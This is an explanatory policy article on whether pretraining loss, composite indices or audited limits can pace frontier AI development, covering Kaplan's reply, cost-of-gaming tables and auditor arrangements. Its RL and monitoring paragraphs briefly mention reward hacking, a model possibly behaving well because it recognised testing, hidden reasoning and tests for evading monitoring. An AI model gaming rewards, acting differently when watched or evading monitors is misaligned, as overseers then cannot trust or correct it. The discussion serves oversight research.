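Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to 机器之心, the loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and an internal model from November has 0.225. These numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which come from a different test.

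Including internal models makes a large difference to the measured pace. Since April, Anthropic's loss has fallen by 0.013 if one counts only released models and by 0.025 if one also counts internal ones. A public index would have missed almost half of the progress, at least until Anthropic released the newer models.

Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute, and an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be before its training finishes. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York use 10^26 as the threshold for deciding which models count as frontier models. Better algorithms had made the threshold out of date without any company having to game it. A target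 for the growth of training compute, such as Nardo's 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, has the same weakness.

As a limit, though, Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks. One is that it misses most of what RL adds:

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

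A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The gap is smaller among the three versions of Claude Sonnet, which score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at the same loss. These figures leave little doubt that a limit on loss alone would have failed between 2024 and early 2025.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, towards the end of pretraining. A developer that did this differently could finish with a worse loss but have an equally capable model after RL. It could also add other training objectives, or let the format of the test drift away from that of the training text. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as you like. Customers don't choose models by their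 loss, so a developer could worsen it and lose almost no business. To lower its ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could discover.

Davidmanheim had argued that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, while conceding that deliberate sabotage would be easy. Both positions make sense, because a company can't easily make a model appear to predict unfamiliar text better than it does, but can easily make it predict worse. Since a limit rewards companies for making their models look worse, Kaplan's argument is the one that matters for pacing.

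The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek points instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent models for misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, although all four had the same kind of later training.

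This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved well because it was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, thinks Kaplan takes the scores too literally but agrees that relying more on RL would be dangerous. But OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

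Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- a broad measure of capability after all training, such as the ECI
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

Anthropic began publishing figures on AI-driven research in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is close to the internal evidence that Cotra and Narayanan both wanted. But the estimate would make a poor basis for a limit in its present form, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models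 and a company could lower it by having an employee formally approve each step.

### How much a cap on perplexity would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much capability would still improve if perplexity stopped falling. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He then fitted an equation of this form:

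ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Log-perplexity here is that of the model before RL, adjusted for differences in tokens. The coefficient c, the yearly rise in scores among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning-model era, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%).

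If this result applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by at most half, rather than stop it. Over two years, capability would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov notes that this could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

He is unsure whether the result applies to them. Under a cap, companies would move money and staff from pretraining to RL, so the 6.9 points could increase. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for benchmarks, in which case part of the 6.9 may not be real improvement. The calculation also mixes two groups, since the 6.9 describes all 19 models and the 13.3 describes only the best ones.

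The share of progress that a cap would remove may also change from year to year. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index while their loss fell by only 0.002, so a cap would have slowed that progress very little. In 2026 loss has been falling quickly, and a cap might remove more than half of the progress. The 52% is best treated as a rough average for one group of models over 18 months.

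### Whether a composite is harder to game

Kaplan's additional measures raise the question of whether a limit would be safer if it were based on several measurements. An advantage of a composite is that changing one of its parts only partly affects the total, but it also lets companies choose which part to change.

Suppose AI companies want to lower a reading by 0.1. Lowering the capability component by that much would cost them $100 million, because customers would notice the weaker products. Lowering the applications component by the same amount would cost $1 million, because the companies could add new features to an existing chatbot instead of selling them separately. The counting rule described earlier would not include those features.

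| What the limit depends on | Cheapest way to lower it by 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Lower capability by 0.1 | $100 million |
| Applications alone | Lower applications by 0.1 | $1 million |
| Average of four components | Lower applications by 0.4 | $4 million |

The composite is harder to game than its weakest component but much easier to game than its strongest. Adding a component that companies can easily manipulate makes a limit worse, even if the composite then describes society more fully. A drop of 0.4 is easier to notice than a drop of 0.1, though, provided the makers publish the components.

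A geometric mean is a particularly risky way to combine components for a limit, because a company could stay within the limit by pushing just one component close to zero. Separate limits for separate measures are safer, because a company has to keep every measure within its limit. A limit on loss at 0.89 together with a limit on Anthropic's index at 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. But separate limits cause more false alarms. If each of four independent limits has a 5% chance of being triggered by mistake in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

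### Auditors, hidden tests and separate numbers

Outside auditors are the most useful safeguard against deliberate gaming, because they can see how a company produced its figures. If they suspected that a company had left pretraining unfinished to worsen the model's loss, they could finish pretraining a copy and see how far the loss fell. They can also test internal models, which nobody outside the company can otherwise measure.

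Their reports may not tell the public much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such redactions are a serious problem for a measure meant to inform people, but a smaller one for a limit, because an auditor can confirm that a company stayed under a limit without publishing the evidence. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, and Karpf's doubts about evaluators' independence apply to that too.

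Hidden tests mainly prevent developers from cheating to get a high score. If an auditor keeps the questions secret, or uses text written after a model's training ended, as Ivanov did, the developer can't train on them. Epoch AI runs its own tests for a similar reason and reports the results whatever they are. But a developer that wants a low score doesn't need to know the questions, since a model trained to predict badly will do badly on any text. Secrecy is therefore better at protecting a public scoreboard than a limit that developers want to stay under.

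Using different numbers to inform people and to limit companies would also help. The composite could describe how fast AI is changing society, while the limits could depend on a few measures of capability that auditors check inside the companies. Companies would then have less reason to distort figures on applications or adoption. The separation may not last, because a legislature can write any published number into law. The makers of the composite can't prevent this, but they can at least state that they did not design it for setting limits and explain which components would be easiest to game.

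The American government has so far concentrated on auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hopes discussing perplexity will further the accord's aims, but neither deadline requires a company to keep its models below any level of capability.
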